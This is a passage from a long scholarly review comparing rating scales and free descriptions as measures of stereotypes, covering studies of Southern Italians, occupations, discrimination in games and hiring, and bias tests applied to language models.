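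The free descriptions broadly matched the ratings. Words about sociability, such as "warm" and "welcoming", were mostly favourable, while words about the other three facets were mostly unfavourable. A broader scale would have hidden part of this agreement, because averaging sociability and morality gives a warmth score of about 3.6, which would make it seem that people see Southern Italians as fairly warm in every respect. Some of the usual gap between ratings and free descriptions may therefore come from using too few scales rather than from using scales at all.

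Both methods also showed the same small difference between participants. Southern Italians used fewer words about low morality than other participants, and rated their own group's morality higher than Northern Italians rated it. This agreement is better evidence that the methods measure the same thing than their similar overall results are, because anyone familiar with Italian culture could have reproduced those results.

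The methods seem to contradict each other when it comes to how the facets relate. The table shows how closely participants' ratings of two facets went together, and how closely the numbers of words they wrote about them did:

| Facets | Correlation between ratings | Correlation between word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and assertiveness | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| Ability and sociability | 0.07 | −0.32 |
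| Ability and morality | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Assertiveness and morality | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Participants who gave higher ratings for ability also tended to give higher ratings for assertiveness, but those who wrote more about ability wrote less about assertiveness. Caldera and Mosso suggest that people may have emphasised one and played down the other.

The limited number of answers could produce the same result. Suppose two people both think that society sees Southern Italians as neither able nor assertive, and each writes four unfavourable words. One writes three words about ability and one about assertiveness, and the other does the reverse. Their counts for ability and assertiveness are negatively related, although their opinions are identical. The opposite signs therefore do not mean that either method has failed.

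Other differences depend on how the researchers coded the words. Of the 204 participants who wrote at least two words, 86 began with one about low ability and 54 with one about high sociability. Many of those 86 may have started with the insult "terrone", the most common answer, which the researchers coded as low ability. The difference may therefore not show that incompetence comes to mind before warmth.

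Caldera and Mosso coded "mafia", which appeared 32 times, as low morality. Someone may associate the south with organised crime without thinking that its residents are dishonest, which may be why the average morality rating was only slightly below the midpoint. As in Sanrey and Yzerbyt's study of autistic people, the coding category was broader than the rating scale.

The instructions also prompted different kinds of answers. Asking for common words encourages people to report insults they would never use, while asking for a comparison with Northern Italians emphasises differences between the two regions. A fairer test would have asked for words that describe how Southern Italians differ from Northern Italians.

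### Ten occupations in five kinds of data

In *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024) compared ratings with four kinds of text. They studied ten occupations because the existing datasets all covered them: politicians, teachers, chief executives, scientists, bankers, accountants, engineers, farmers, lawyers and nurses. The ratings and free descriptions came from the 2022 study by Nicolas and colleagues.

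| Source | Average amount per group | What the writers or raters were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 57 people | Rating how society views the group |
| Free descriptions | Up to six answers from each of the same people | Writing whatever came to mind |
| StereoSet | 55 sentences | Writing stereotypes on request |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 81 sentences | Answering questions about North Americans' descriptions, stereotypes and beliefs |
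| Twitter | 2,830 tweets | Posting for their own reasons |

The team began with an average of 118,768 tweets per group, posted between January and October 2022, and discarded about 98%. They kept tweets from the United States and Canada in which an adjective followed "are", as in "nurses are angry". They excluded descriptions of actions, such as nurses going on strike, and statements about only some members of a group. Earlier research had found that people tend to express stereotypes in abstract terms such as adjectives.

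Fraser and colleagues then used their projection method to place each text on six axes, one for each of the four facets, one for status and one for beliefs. They defined the axes with the words from the rating scales and their opposites. They averaged the scores for each group and checked whether the ten groups came out in the same order as in the ratings.

For this they used a rank correlation, which equals 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ten groups, it is calculated by squaring the difference between each group's two ranks, adding up the squares, multiplying the total by 6, dividing by 990 and subtracting the result from 1.

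The correlation between the text and the ratings was above 0.5 for morality and status in every kind of text. For sociability, it was 0.56 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for StereoSet, but negative for Twitter. The correlations for beliefs were only moderate in every source, and those for assertiveness were also relatively weak.

Fraser and colleagues link these results partly to how often people mention each dimension. Morality came up often and beliefs very rarely, so the scores for beliefs depend on few sentences. The ratings themselves suggest another reason. The next table converts them back to the original scale from 1 to 5:

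| Dimension | Lowest-rated group | Highest-rated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Politicians (1.8) | Farmers (4.2) | 2.4 |
| Status | Farmers (2.1) | Chief executives (4.5) | 2.3 |
| Ability | Politicians (2.8) | Engineers (4.7) | 1.9 |
| Beliefs (higher is more conservative) | Scientists (2.6) | Farmers (4.3) | 1.6 |
| Sociability | Lawyers (2.8) | Nurses (4.1) | 1.3 |
| Assertiveness | Farmers (3.5) | Chief executives (4.3) | 0.8 |

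The text matched the ratings most consistently on the two dimensions where the groups differed most. On assertiveness, all ten groups were within 0.8 points of one another, so small errors in either measure could change their order. A low rank correlation for assertiveness may therefore result more from the choice of groups than from the text.

### Farmers, nurses and politicians

Even the free descriptions, which came from the same people as the ratings, correlated with them at only 0.53 for assertiveness. This was mainly because of farmers, who ranked last of the ten groups in the ratings but second in the free descriptions. That difference accounts for more than four fifths of the disagreement, measured by squared differences in rank (64 of the total of about 78 implied by the correlation).

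Fraser and colleagues think that the raters understood "assertive" narrowly, as pushy or demanding. But many people described farmers as "hard-working" or "strong", and the model scores these words as assertive. The ratings and the model therefore measured different things under the same name. Counting words from the dictionaries matched the ratings better than the model did on this dimension, so the mismatch does not mean that free descriptions contain no information about assertiveness.

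Fraser and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in 2021, when they compared StereoSet with surveys of 24 groups. Words such as "dangerous" and "violent" imply that someone can carry out their goals, so the model may count them as signs of competence. Survey respondents probably have something else in mind when they rate how "competent" and "skilled" a group is.

The negative correlation for sociability on Twitter has different causes. Raters put nurses first for sociability and accountants near the bottom. But many tweets from 2022 described nurses as tired, frustrated or not OK because of the pandemic, and the model scored these descriptions as unsociable. The team had kept only adjectives to capture lasting traits, but "tired" describes a temporary state. Scoring exhaustion as unfriendliness is a measurement error. Some tweets also called accountants great fun, probably sarcastically,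 and the model processed them as literal statements.

Descriptions of politicians show how much the writer's purpose matters. Raters gave politicians 4.0 out of 5 for assertiveness, while many tweets called them spineless. Both may be accurate, because the raters were describing how society views politicians, while the tweets came from people who wanted politicians to act.

Whether somebody asked for stereotypes may matter more than whether a person or a computer wrote the text. StereoSet, which people wrote, and ChatGPT's output correlated above 0.5 on every dimension except ability. However, language models learn from human writing, so the two sources are not fully independent.

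### How much ten groups can show

With only ten groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.43 for sociability and 0.53 for assertiveness are all below this. The text and the ratings may still be related, because a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance with so few groups. An approximate 95% confidence interval for 0.56 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

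The difference between ChatGPT's 0.56 and StereoSet's 0.43 is therefore no reason to prefer ChatGPT as a source. A correlation "above 0.5" is also not necessarily significant. Comparing the three sources of full sentences with the ratings on six dimensions gives 18 correlations, so about one would pass the significance test by chance even if none of the relationships were real.

Collecting more tweets would make each group's score more precise, but it would not solve this problem, because there would still be only ten groups to rank. The groups are also all occupations, whose names tell people something about skill and income, so the results for ability and status may not apply to ethnic or religious groups.

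### Content that appears in only one source

Ratings can make stereotypes look more alike than they are. Scientists, nurses and chief executives all scored at least 4 out of 5 for ability. But when Fraser and colleagues used a computer to group similar texts into topics, scientists appeared as intelligent and analytical, nurses as hard-working and caring, and chief executives as strategic, cunning or ruthless. Teachers scored 4.1 for morality, which took the form of kindness in the StereoSet sentences and strict discipline in the ChatGPT texts.

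The text also contained stereotypes that none of the six dimensions covers. Scientists appeared as male, nurses as female and sometimes as sexually attractive, and engineers as nerdy. StereoSet and Twitter included the antisemitic stereotype that bankers are Jewish, but the topics from the free descriptions and ChatGPT did not. Fraser and colleagues point out that ratings and ChatGPT's answers tend to miss the most offensive stereotypes, which are the most important to counter.

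Such findings can change what a campaign against stereotypes does. According to the ratings, society already sees scientists as able and moral, so little seems to need correcting. But the text suggests that a campaign to attract women to science should challenge the idea that scientists are men.

However, the topics do not show how common a stereotype is, and Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that different settings could have produced different topics. The example tweet about Jewish bankers accuses the political left of believing the stereotype. It shows that the writer knows the stereotype, but not that the writer or the left believes it.

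Ratings can also show content that is missing from the text. Farmers scored 4.3 for being traditional and conservative, the highest of the ten groups, but Fraser and colleagues report that people rarely say this explicitly on social media, perhaps because they expect readers to know it. Some of the text did reflect the stereotype, since ChatGPT described farmers as conservative and beliefs came up slightly more often for farmers than for other groups. If the team had used only Twitter, they might have wrongly concluded that people don't hold this stereotype.

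Fraser and colleagues say the hidden belief is that most farmers are religious and right-wing. But the scales covered only "traditional" and "conservative", and a rater might call farmers traditional because they work family land, without thinking about religion or politics. Free descriptions could help establish what raters mean.

A rating scale can also lead raters to form opinions they did not already hold. Accountants scored 3.9 for being traditional and conservative. Some raters may have believed this for years, while others may have decided it only because the questionnaire required an answer. A belief that people express only when asked could still influence them, but researchers have less reason to assume that it comes to mind when people meet an accountant.

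Gaps in closed measures are easier to fill than gaps in open ones. Once free descriptions show that "male" belongs on a rating scale, researchers can add it, much as Ji and colleagues did with "dangerous work" for firefighters. It is harder to get people to volunteer what they consider too obvious or too offensive to write.

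## Predicting attitudes and discrimination

In the comparison of ten occupations, farmers ranked last for assertiveness in ratings but second in free descriptions. Researchers can choose between such measures by checking which one better predicts how people judge and treat a group.

The strength of the evidence that a stereotype measure predicts attitudes or discrimination depends on the outcome used. Attitudes reported on the same questionnaire as the stereotypes are the easiest outcome to collect but provide the weakest evidence, because respondents may simply keep their answers consistent. Reports of how people behave and choices in imaginary scenarios provide slightly stronger evidence. Researchers also use economic games, in which people divide sums of money, sometimes for real payments. The strongest evidence comes from records of what people did without knowing that researchers were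 watching, such as whether an employer replied to a job application.

### The BIAS map

*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) extended the stereotype content model from stereotypes and emotions to behaviour. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". The theory classifies behaviour as helpful (facilitation) or harmful, and as active or passive. Active behaviour takes more deliberate effort than passive behaviour. For example, hiring a member of a disliked group because it is convenient counts as passive facilitation.

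Warmth should predict active behaviour, because people feel a need to react to someone's good or bad intentions. Competence should predict passive behaviour, because able groups have resources that make them worth associating with. A group that seems warm but incompetent should therefore get mixed treatment. Elderly people, for example, may receive help but also patronising speech and poor medical care.

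To test this, the researchers surveyed 571 American adults by telephone, using a nationally representative sample. Each person rated four of 20 groups on stereotypes, emotions and behaviour. The table shows the predicted links, with the correlations across the 20 groups in brackets:

| Behaviour | Words in the survey | Predicted by stereotype | Predicted by emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active facilitation | Help, protect | Warmth (0.73) | Admiration (0.59), pity (0.51) |
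| Active harm | Attack, fight | Warmth (−0.55) | Contempt (0.93), envy (0.22) |
| Passive facilitation | Cooperate with, associate with | Competence (0.77) | Admiration (0.95), envy (0.57) |
| Passive harm | Exclude, demean | Competence (−0.68) | Contempt (0.48), pity (0.65) |

Every link was statistically significant except the one between envy and active harm. The four correlations between stereotypes and behaviour were weaker in individual respondents' answers, where they ranged in size from 0.34 to 0.64.

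The pattern was less specific than the theory predicts. Across group averages and individual answers, 23 of the 24 predicted correlations were significant, but so were 15 of the 24 that the theory did not predict. In individual answers, for example, warmth correlated more strongly with passive facilitation (0.53) than with active facilitation (0.47). Cuddy and colleagues point out that most of the unpredicted correlations appeared in the individual answers, where the large sample made even small ones significant. A general liking or disliking of each group could also produce many of them.

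Emotions usually predicted behaviour better than stereotypes did, and statistically accounted for much of the link between stereotypes and behaviour. Contempt fully accounted for the link between low warmth and active harm, but envy accounted for none of the links. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that people attack envied groups mainly when a society is under stress, as Germany was before the Nazis' persecution of the Jews. In a follow-up study of 45 people, anger accounted for the link between envy and active harm.

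A Norwegian replication with 244 participants, *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, again found that emotions connected stereotypes with behaviour, but only one emotion did so for each behaviour, where the theory predicts two. More recent research also separates the four facets of warmth and competence. *Facets of Social Evaluation Differentially Predict Intergroup Bias* (2025) reports that these facets differ in how they predict bias towards occupational and migrant groups.

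The 2007 paper also included experiments on cause and effect. In one, students read about an invented immigrant group. Those told the group was warm expected it to receive more active help and less active harm than those told it was cold, and both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations. Competence had effects of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations on expected passive behaviour.

These experiments show that stereotypes can change what people expect to happen to a group. They do not measure discrimination, and neither does the telephone survey, in which respondents judged how Americans in general perceive and treat each group. A respondent who says that Americans despise drug addicts will probably also say that Americans exclude them, whether or not the respondent has ever seen it happen.

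### Dividing money

Jenkins, Karashchuk and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting human behavior toward members of different social groups*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They recruited 304 Americans online, who made 20 decisions about sharing $10, each with a different recipient. Participants knew one fact about each recipient, such as "occupation: nurse" or "nationality: Irish". When every dollar they gave up was worth a dollar to the recipient, they gave an average of $5.05 to a homeless person, $4.91 to an elderly person, $1.85 to a drug addict and $1.70 to a lawyer.

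Another 251 people rated the recipients on 31 traits, and the researchers combined these ratings into scores for warmth and competence. Because the stereotypes and the decisions came from different people, a wish to give consistent answers cannot explain a link between them.

The researchers then modelled how much players cared about each recipient's money. In the model, a player who has more than the recipient gives each of the recipient's dollars a weight between 0 and 1, and each of their own dollars the remainder. Suppose the weight is 0.3 for a lawyer and 0.6 for a nurse:

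- Giving the lawyer a dollar adds 0.3 and costs 0.7, so the player keeps the money.
- Giving the nurse a dollar adds 0.6 and costs 0.4, so the player gives until both have the same amount. Beyond that point a different weight applies.
- If each dollar the player gives up becomes three for the recipient, giving to the lawyer adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and still costs 0.7, so the lawyer gets money too.

The researchers varied this exchange rate to find out whether stereotypes change the weight or add a fixed bonus for favoured groups. A change in the weight fitted the decisions better than a fixed bonus did. Players were more reluctant to end up with more than a recipient who seemed warm, and more reluctant to end up with less than one who seemed competent. Overall, players gave more to recipients who seemed warmer and less to those who seemed more competent.

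Without stereotypes, the model explained 46% of the variation in average gifts across recipients and exchange rates. Adding warmth and competence raised this to 68%. To test the model on recipients it had not been fitted to, the researchers left out each recipient in turn and predicted the gifts from the other 19. These predictions explained 61% of the variation. The weights from the online sample also explained 70% of the variation in gifts made by 193 students at Berkeley. A further study with real payments gave similar results.

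### From the game to the field

Jenkins and colleagues then looked at two earlier field experiments by other researchers. In one, employers in Canada received made-up résumés under 44 names, such as Emily Brown, Lei Li and Rahul Kaur. In the other, professors at American universities received mentoring requests under 20 names. New samples of 119 and 199 people rated how warm and competent the names seemed.

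In both experiments, the ratings predicted reply rates better than chance, even for names that the researchers had left out when fitting the model. For the Canadian employers, the predictions explained roughly 20% to 35% of the variation in reply rates between the left-out names. Higher warmth ratings again predicted more replies and higher competence ratings again predicted fewer, but the effect of warmth was about three times as large.

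This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire can provide, but the test was easier than it sounds for two reasons. The researchers refitted the model to the field data instead of using the weights from the game to predict employers' replies. And when they left out one name, the data still included others from the same ethnic group. A model that had only learned that employers rarely call back applicants with Pakistani names would also predict the replies to another Pakistani name fairly well. Leaving out all the names from one ethnic group at a time would be a harder test.

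The results also do not establish that warmth itself was the cause. The résumés were otherwise comparable, so the names caused the difference in employers' replies, but a name that sounds warm may also sound more familiar or suggest fluent English. In the game, perceived wealth could explain much of what the researchers attributed to competence.

### Callbacks in North America

In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) conducted a broader test using 21 existing hiring experiments from the United States and Canada. Employers in those experiments had received closely matched résumés that differed in a signal of group membership, either the applicant's name or another detail, such as a position in a gay and lesbian student group. A separate sample of 787 people rated the signals for warmth and competence from 0 to 100.

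Eight of the experiments varied names. Warmth and competence ratings of the names correlated at 0.78, so the researchers combined them into a single score for how favourable a name seemed. As expected, this score correlated positively with callback rates in all eight experiments, at 0.33 on average (p = 0.03).

The strength of the link varied greatly between experiments. The prediction interval, the range in which the correlation from a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.40 to 0.81. A company that used the ratings to forecast discrimination in its own hiring could therefore find no relationship, or even the opposite of the one it expected.

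Average ratings of Black and white names also differed by only a few points on the 100-point scales, although Black names received about 20% fewer callbacks in these experiments (a gap that was only marginally significant, at p = 0.07). Raters may have been reluctant to give Black names low scores. If so, the ratings understate the stereotype that employers act on.

For signals other than names, favourable ratings did not reliably predict callbacks (p = 0.12), and the model accounted for only about 3% of the differences between results. The relationship was positive in two of the four experiments that varied sexuality and negative in the other two. Results for parenthood and wealth were also mixed, while those for nationality were more consistently positive.

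Some of these failures may come from weak data. Most such experiments used only a few signals, raters disagreed about some of them, and an employer who skims a résumé may not notice a club membership. But general favourability may also be the wrong thing to measure. An employer could think mothers are kind and capable and still not call one back, for fear that she will want shorter hours.

### What a second measure adds

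Competence reduced generosity in the game and callbacks in the Canadian data. In Gallo and colleagues' experiments with names, competence correlated positively with callbacks, though not quite significantly (r = 0.26, p = 0.09). Accounting for the overlap between warmth and competence removes part of the apparent contradiction.

A measure has incremental validity if it improves a prediction beyond what another measure already achieves. To test this, researchers compare two models, one with the first measure alone and one with both. They usually compare R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. With Gallo and colleagues' averages for names, the comparison looks like this:

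- Warmth alone correlates with callbacks at 0.34, so R² = 0.34² ≈ 0.116.
- With competence added, R² = (0.34² + 0.26² − 2 × 0.34 × 0.26 × 0.78) / (1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.116.

Competence adds essentially nothing to warmth as a predictor of callbacks. If the two had been unrelated, R² would have risen to 0.34² + 0.26² ≈ 0.183. But names that seem competent also tend to seem warm, and warmth already accounts for what the two have in common. The calculation is rough because it treats averages from eight quite different experiments as if they came from one. Still, it shows how competence can correlate positively with callbacks by itself but have no effect, or a negative one, once warmth is in the model.

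The type of job may explain some of the remaining difference. In an exploratory analysis of one experiment, Gallo and colleagues found that competence was strongly related to callbacks for jobs requiring technical skill (0.83 after controlling for warmth). In another experiment, the relationship was slightly negative and not significant.

The overlap also raises doubts about using two dimensions in hiring research. According to HCAMag's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, a meta-analysis of 204 samples led by Brian Swider found that warmth and competence tend to merge into one overall impression when people first meet at work. The SCM's mixed stereotypes may matter more when people think about whole groups than when they judge one applicant.

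### Adding free descriptions to ratings

The same comparison of models can show whether free descriptions are worth collecting as well as ratings, and Nicolas and colleagues made it in their third SSCM study. The 402 participants classified their own three answers about each group, then rated the groups on the usual scales. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how positively society views each group.

The researchers expected a rating to predict attitudes better when the dimension was more representative of what the person had written. For example, if two people both rated nurses 4 for warmth but only one had described them as "kind" and "caring", that person's rating should better predict how favourably they think society views nurses.

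The results supported this for both warmth (p = 0.044) and competence (p = 0.004). The table shows how many standard deviations the overall evaluation rose for each standard deviation in the rating:

| Rating | No answers about the dimension | All three answers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Competence | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The difference for competence is substantial, and the researchers found largely the same pattern in Study 1 and in a replication of Study 3. But warmth ratings predicted the overall evaluation fairly well even for people who had written nothing about warmth, so free descriptions mostly refined the predictions from ratings rather than replacing them.

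The order of the tasks may have contributed. Someone who has just written three words about a group's friendliness, and then classified all three as "friendly", is already thinking about friendliness when giving an overall evaluation. To rule this out, researchers could collect the evaluations first or on another day.

Nicolas and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained useful information beyond the best-known dimensions. Ratings of warmth, competence, status and beliefs gave an R² of 0.475, and adding the 512 numbers in the answers' word embeddings raised it to 0.545.

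A gain of 0.07 would be valuable if it held up, but extra predictors can raise R² even when they are meaningless. In an ordinary regression on about 2,400 descriptions, the number in this study, adding 512 columns of random numbers would raise R² from 0.475 to about 0.59 on average. Nicolas and colleagues used regularised regression, which reduces this problem by shrinking the influence of unhelpful predictors. However, the main article describes no test on held-out data of the kind Jenkins and colleagues ran, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with new people or new groups.

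Even if a gain remained, it would not show that health or appearance had produced it, because the 512 numbers also reflect how pleasant the words are and which group they describe. For example, the answer "surgery" might help the model identify the group as doctors, whom people rated highly in its training data. Testing the model on groups absent from that data would remove this advantage.

### Six imaginary decisions

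The fourth SSCM study examined decisions rather than overall evaluations. Its 418 participants imagined setting priorities for various programmes and rated how much they would prioritise each of three groups. They then described the groups in their own words and rated them on 13 scales, including new ones such as "healthy", "sad" and "unique".

For each scenario, Nicolas and colleagues picked out a kind of content that should matter. The table shows standardised effects from models that included both representativeness in the free descriptions and the scale rating:

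| Scenario | Content | Representativeness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a COVID-19 vaccine | Health | 0.051 (p = 0.023) | 0.018 (p = 0.489) |
| Psychological counselling | Emotion | 0.053 (p = 0.036) | 0.058 (p = 0.028) |
| Inclusion in the community or workplace | Deviance | −0.022 (p = 0.365) | 0.197 (p < 0.001) |
| Protection from unfair immigration stops | Geography | 0.054 (p = 0.027) | −0.060 (p = 0.022) |
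| Preventing discrimination by face recognition | Appearance | −0.048 (p = 0.072) | 0.181 (p < 0.001) |
| Preventing discrimination based on LinkedIn profiles | Social groups | −0.043 (p = 0.024) | No scale |

The article's text swaps the results for health and geography, so the figures here follow its table.

The effects of representativeness were tiny. For example, a person whose description of a group contained one standard deviation more health content gave that group only about 0.05 standard deviations more priority for a vaccine. Four of the six effects were significant, one of them negative, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six scenarios. The two large effects, for deviance and appearance, came from ratings.

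The results chosen for the table also favoured the theory. For emotion, the table includes the rating for "sad" but not the one for "angry", which had no significant effect. For appearance, it includes how recognisable a group's features are but not how attractive the group is. The article's description of the method also names appearance as what should matter for LinkedIn profiles, while its table lists social groups. A close replication reproduced most but not all of the effects.

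The study supports measuring more kinds of content more strongly than it supports using free descriptions to do so. A scale for how unusual a group seems predicted support for inclusion programmes, and researchers can add such a scale to any questionnaire. Free descriptions had a clearer advantage in predicting vaccine priority, which was related to how much people wrote about a group's health but not to ratings of how healthy the group was. Free descriptions are also less tiring to complete than scales when researchers want to cover many kinds of content.

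### What a fair comparison would need

Rating scales have predicted recorded decisions by employers and professors, though not consistently. The SSCM studies tested free descriptions only against evaluations and imaginary choices made by the people who wrote the descriptions. The evidence for predicting recorded decisions is therefore stronger for rating scales, but these studies did not test whether free descriptions can predict them too.

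Researchers could run much of that test without sending out new résumés, because Gallo and colleagues have published their data. They could randomly assign new participants either to describe the same names in their own words or to rate them on warmth and competence. A third sample could rate the names on a longer set of scales covering content such as health, beliefs and foreignness. If free descriptions predicted callbacks better than the two standard scales but no better than the longer set, their advantage would come from covering more content, and researchers could get the same benefit by adding scales.

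The researchers would have to decide how to code the descriptions before looking at the callbacks, then test each model on ethnic groups and experiments it had not been fitted to. If warmth already explains about 12% of the variation in callbacks, they would need roughly 340 independent names to detect a further 2% with 80% power. The eight experiments include about twice that many, but names from the same experiment or ethnic group are not fully independent.

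Even this test would only compare how well the measures capture widely shared stereotypes, because the people describing the names would not be the employers who made the decisions. To find out whether employers' own stereotypes predict their hiring decisions, researchers would have to measure those stereotypes in the employers themselves, long enough before or after the decisions that neither influenced the other.

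## Human stereotype measures applied to language models

Researchers who test language models for stereotypes have borrowed both kinds of human measure. In closed tests, they supply the attributes, and the model picks a word or gives a rating. In open tests, the model lists characteristics of a group or writes a story, and the researchers look for patterns. Researchers use most of these tests to find out whether models might treat people unfairly, but some also hope to use models as a cheap substitute for survey respondents.

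A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next or fill a gap. Researchers could read those probabilities directly in the models of around 2020. Many newer models are commercial products that return only text, so later tests mostly rely on that text.

### Choosing between sentences

In *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021) had models choose how to complete sentences. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (meant as its opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). The nonsense option identifies models that appear unbiased only because they can't distinguish sensible completions from nonsense.

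A model's score combines two percentages. The first is how often it gives a sensible option a higher probability than the nonsense one. The second is how often it gives the stereotype a higher probability than the opposite, ideally 50%. A model with 90% on the first and 60% on the second scores 90 × (40 / 50) = 72, where 40 is the smaller of 60 and 100 − 60. It would have scored 90 if it had no preference for stereotypes.

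An overall score near the ideal can hide strong biases on individual topics. A model that chose the stereotype in every item about race and the opposite in an equal number of items about occupations would score exactly 50%. StereoSet also has relatively few items on religion and gender. As *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out, a model can therefore seem fairer overall because it improved on the topics with the most items.

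*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) keeps the attribute fixed and changes the group. An item based on the same belief might pair "Girls are soft" with "Boys are soft". The test measures how probable the shared words are given each group, so it doesn't matter that "girls" and "boys" are not equally common. Crowdworkers who checked samples from both datasets accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items.

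Even at 80%, one item in five failed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined what each item in both datasets could measure. They objected that the creators had not said clearly what counted as a stereotype or why it was harmful. Some items contained no recognisable stereotype, some had language errors, and in others the two sentences differed in more than the intended way. The item about girls has this last problem. "Determined" is not the opposite of "soft", so a model could favour "soft" for reasons unrelated to gender, such as how often the word appears in comparisons.

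These are problems of content validity, and a larger dataset would not fix them. The crowdworkers who wrote the items also worked without a theory of which attributes to cover.

### Trait scales without respondents

*Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words in sentences. It took its attributes from the ABC model of stereotypes, which has 16 pairs of opposites, such as powerless–powerful and conservative–liberal.

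One measure is how much naming a group raises the probability of a trait. Suppose a model gives "smart" a probability of 0.02 in "Asians are ___" but only 0.005 when the group is also blank. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.02 / 0.005, or about 1.39. Subtracting the score for the opposite trait gives the group's position on the scale.

Cao and colleagues also devised the sensitivity test, which calculates how much the model's final layer would have to change before a trait became its top prediction for the gap. Two traits can have the same low probability even though the model was trained on thousands of sentences about one group and very few about the other. In that case, a small change might reverse the result for the second group.

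For comparison, they asked Americans to rate 25 groups on the same scales "as viewed by American society". Of 247 participants, 114 failed the attention and consistency checks. *SODAPOP* (2022), which reused the ratings to check another bias test, reports average power ratings of 46.8 out of 100 for women and 81.4 for men.

The sensitivity test matched these ratings best, but only moderately, and even this result may slightly overstate the agreement. The wording of the sentence affected the results, so Cao and colleagues first ran a pilot to find the wordings that agreed best with human answers. With an arbitrary wording, BERT might agree less with human ratings.

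Unlike StereoSet's handwritten items, the scales made it easy to add new groups, but they captured less detail. Cao and colleagues note that traits as general as "repellent" cannot capture a specific stereotype such as the angry Black woman.

### Race by name and by dialect

All these tests name the group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when race is only implied, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, an earlier version of *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and texts in standard American English. The models then predicted which adjectives from the Princeton trilogy described the writer. In one version of the test, the two sets of texts had the same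 meaning.

The researchers also asked the models about African Americans by name. These are the five adjectives most strongly associated with each:

| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Princeton students, published 1933 | Lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Princeton students, published 2012 | Loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
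| GPT-4, dialect only | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Katz and Braly's students chose "superstitious" very often, but the 1933 list leaves it out, probably because the method needs words that the models store as a single unit.

Across 12 versions of five models, the adjectives linked to the dialect agreed most with the 1933 survey and less with each later one, falling close to chance for the 2012 survey. Adjectives given in response to the group's name agreed more with later surveys. In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them or sentence them to death.

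Hofmann and colleagues describe the dialect stereotypes as more negative than any ever recorded from people in experiments. These stereotypes contrast strikingly with GPT-4's answers about the named group, but the comparison with people is less reliable because the Princeton students responded to a group's name rather than a sample of speech. Students in 1932 might have chosen even harsher words for the writer of a text in dialect, and students today might also judge the writer more harshly than the group. A fair comparison would give people the same texts and adjectives as the models.

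A dialect can also suggest that the writer is poor, young or writing informally. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the results could be explained by negative responses to dialects in general, or to any departure from standard English, and found that neither explained them. The test still measures a stereotype of people who write in African American English, and many African Americans do not write that way.

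### Passing explicit tests

By 2024, leading models did well on the standard bias tests. On BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time, according to *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 also treated groups much the same on two other tests.

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. Timing a chatbot's responses would reveal little, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. In another, it labeled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl".

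One study tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts. On average, the models gave stereotypical answers for 19 of the 21. In a second test, the models had to choose between two people. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. These choices were also biased for 19 stereotypes, though less strongly.

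The test format may explain part of the contrast with BBQ. BBQ lets a model answer that it cannot tell, while the association test requires a label for every word. A model with only a slight leaning can pass BBQ by abstaining and still produce a one-sided list in the association test. The models never refused the association test, but they refused about 20% of the decision tests.

The race example also uses colour words as labels. English speakers write of black moods and dark days without thinking of race, so some of the result may reflect associations with the colour rather than with race. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found less bias when the labels were names of African origin. The decisions about Julia and Ben avoid both the colour problem and the artificial sorting, so they are more convincing evidence that models could disadvantage someone.

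### Ratings of 34 Chinese regions

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied scales in the style of the stereotype content model to six much newer language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models rated their "default impression" of people from each of China's 34 provinces and other top-level regions on four warmth traits and four competence traits, using a scale from 1 to 5.

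Regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. The correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and was significant for every model except GPT-5.4. The models largely agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth. Across the 31 mainland regions, competence scores rose with the size of the regional economy (0.81 on average) and warmth scores fell slightly (−0.33).

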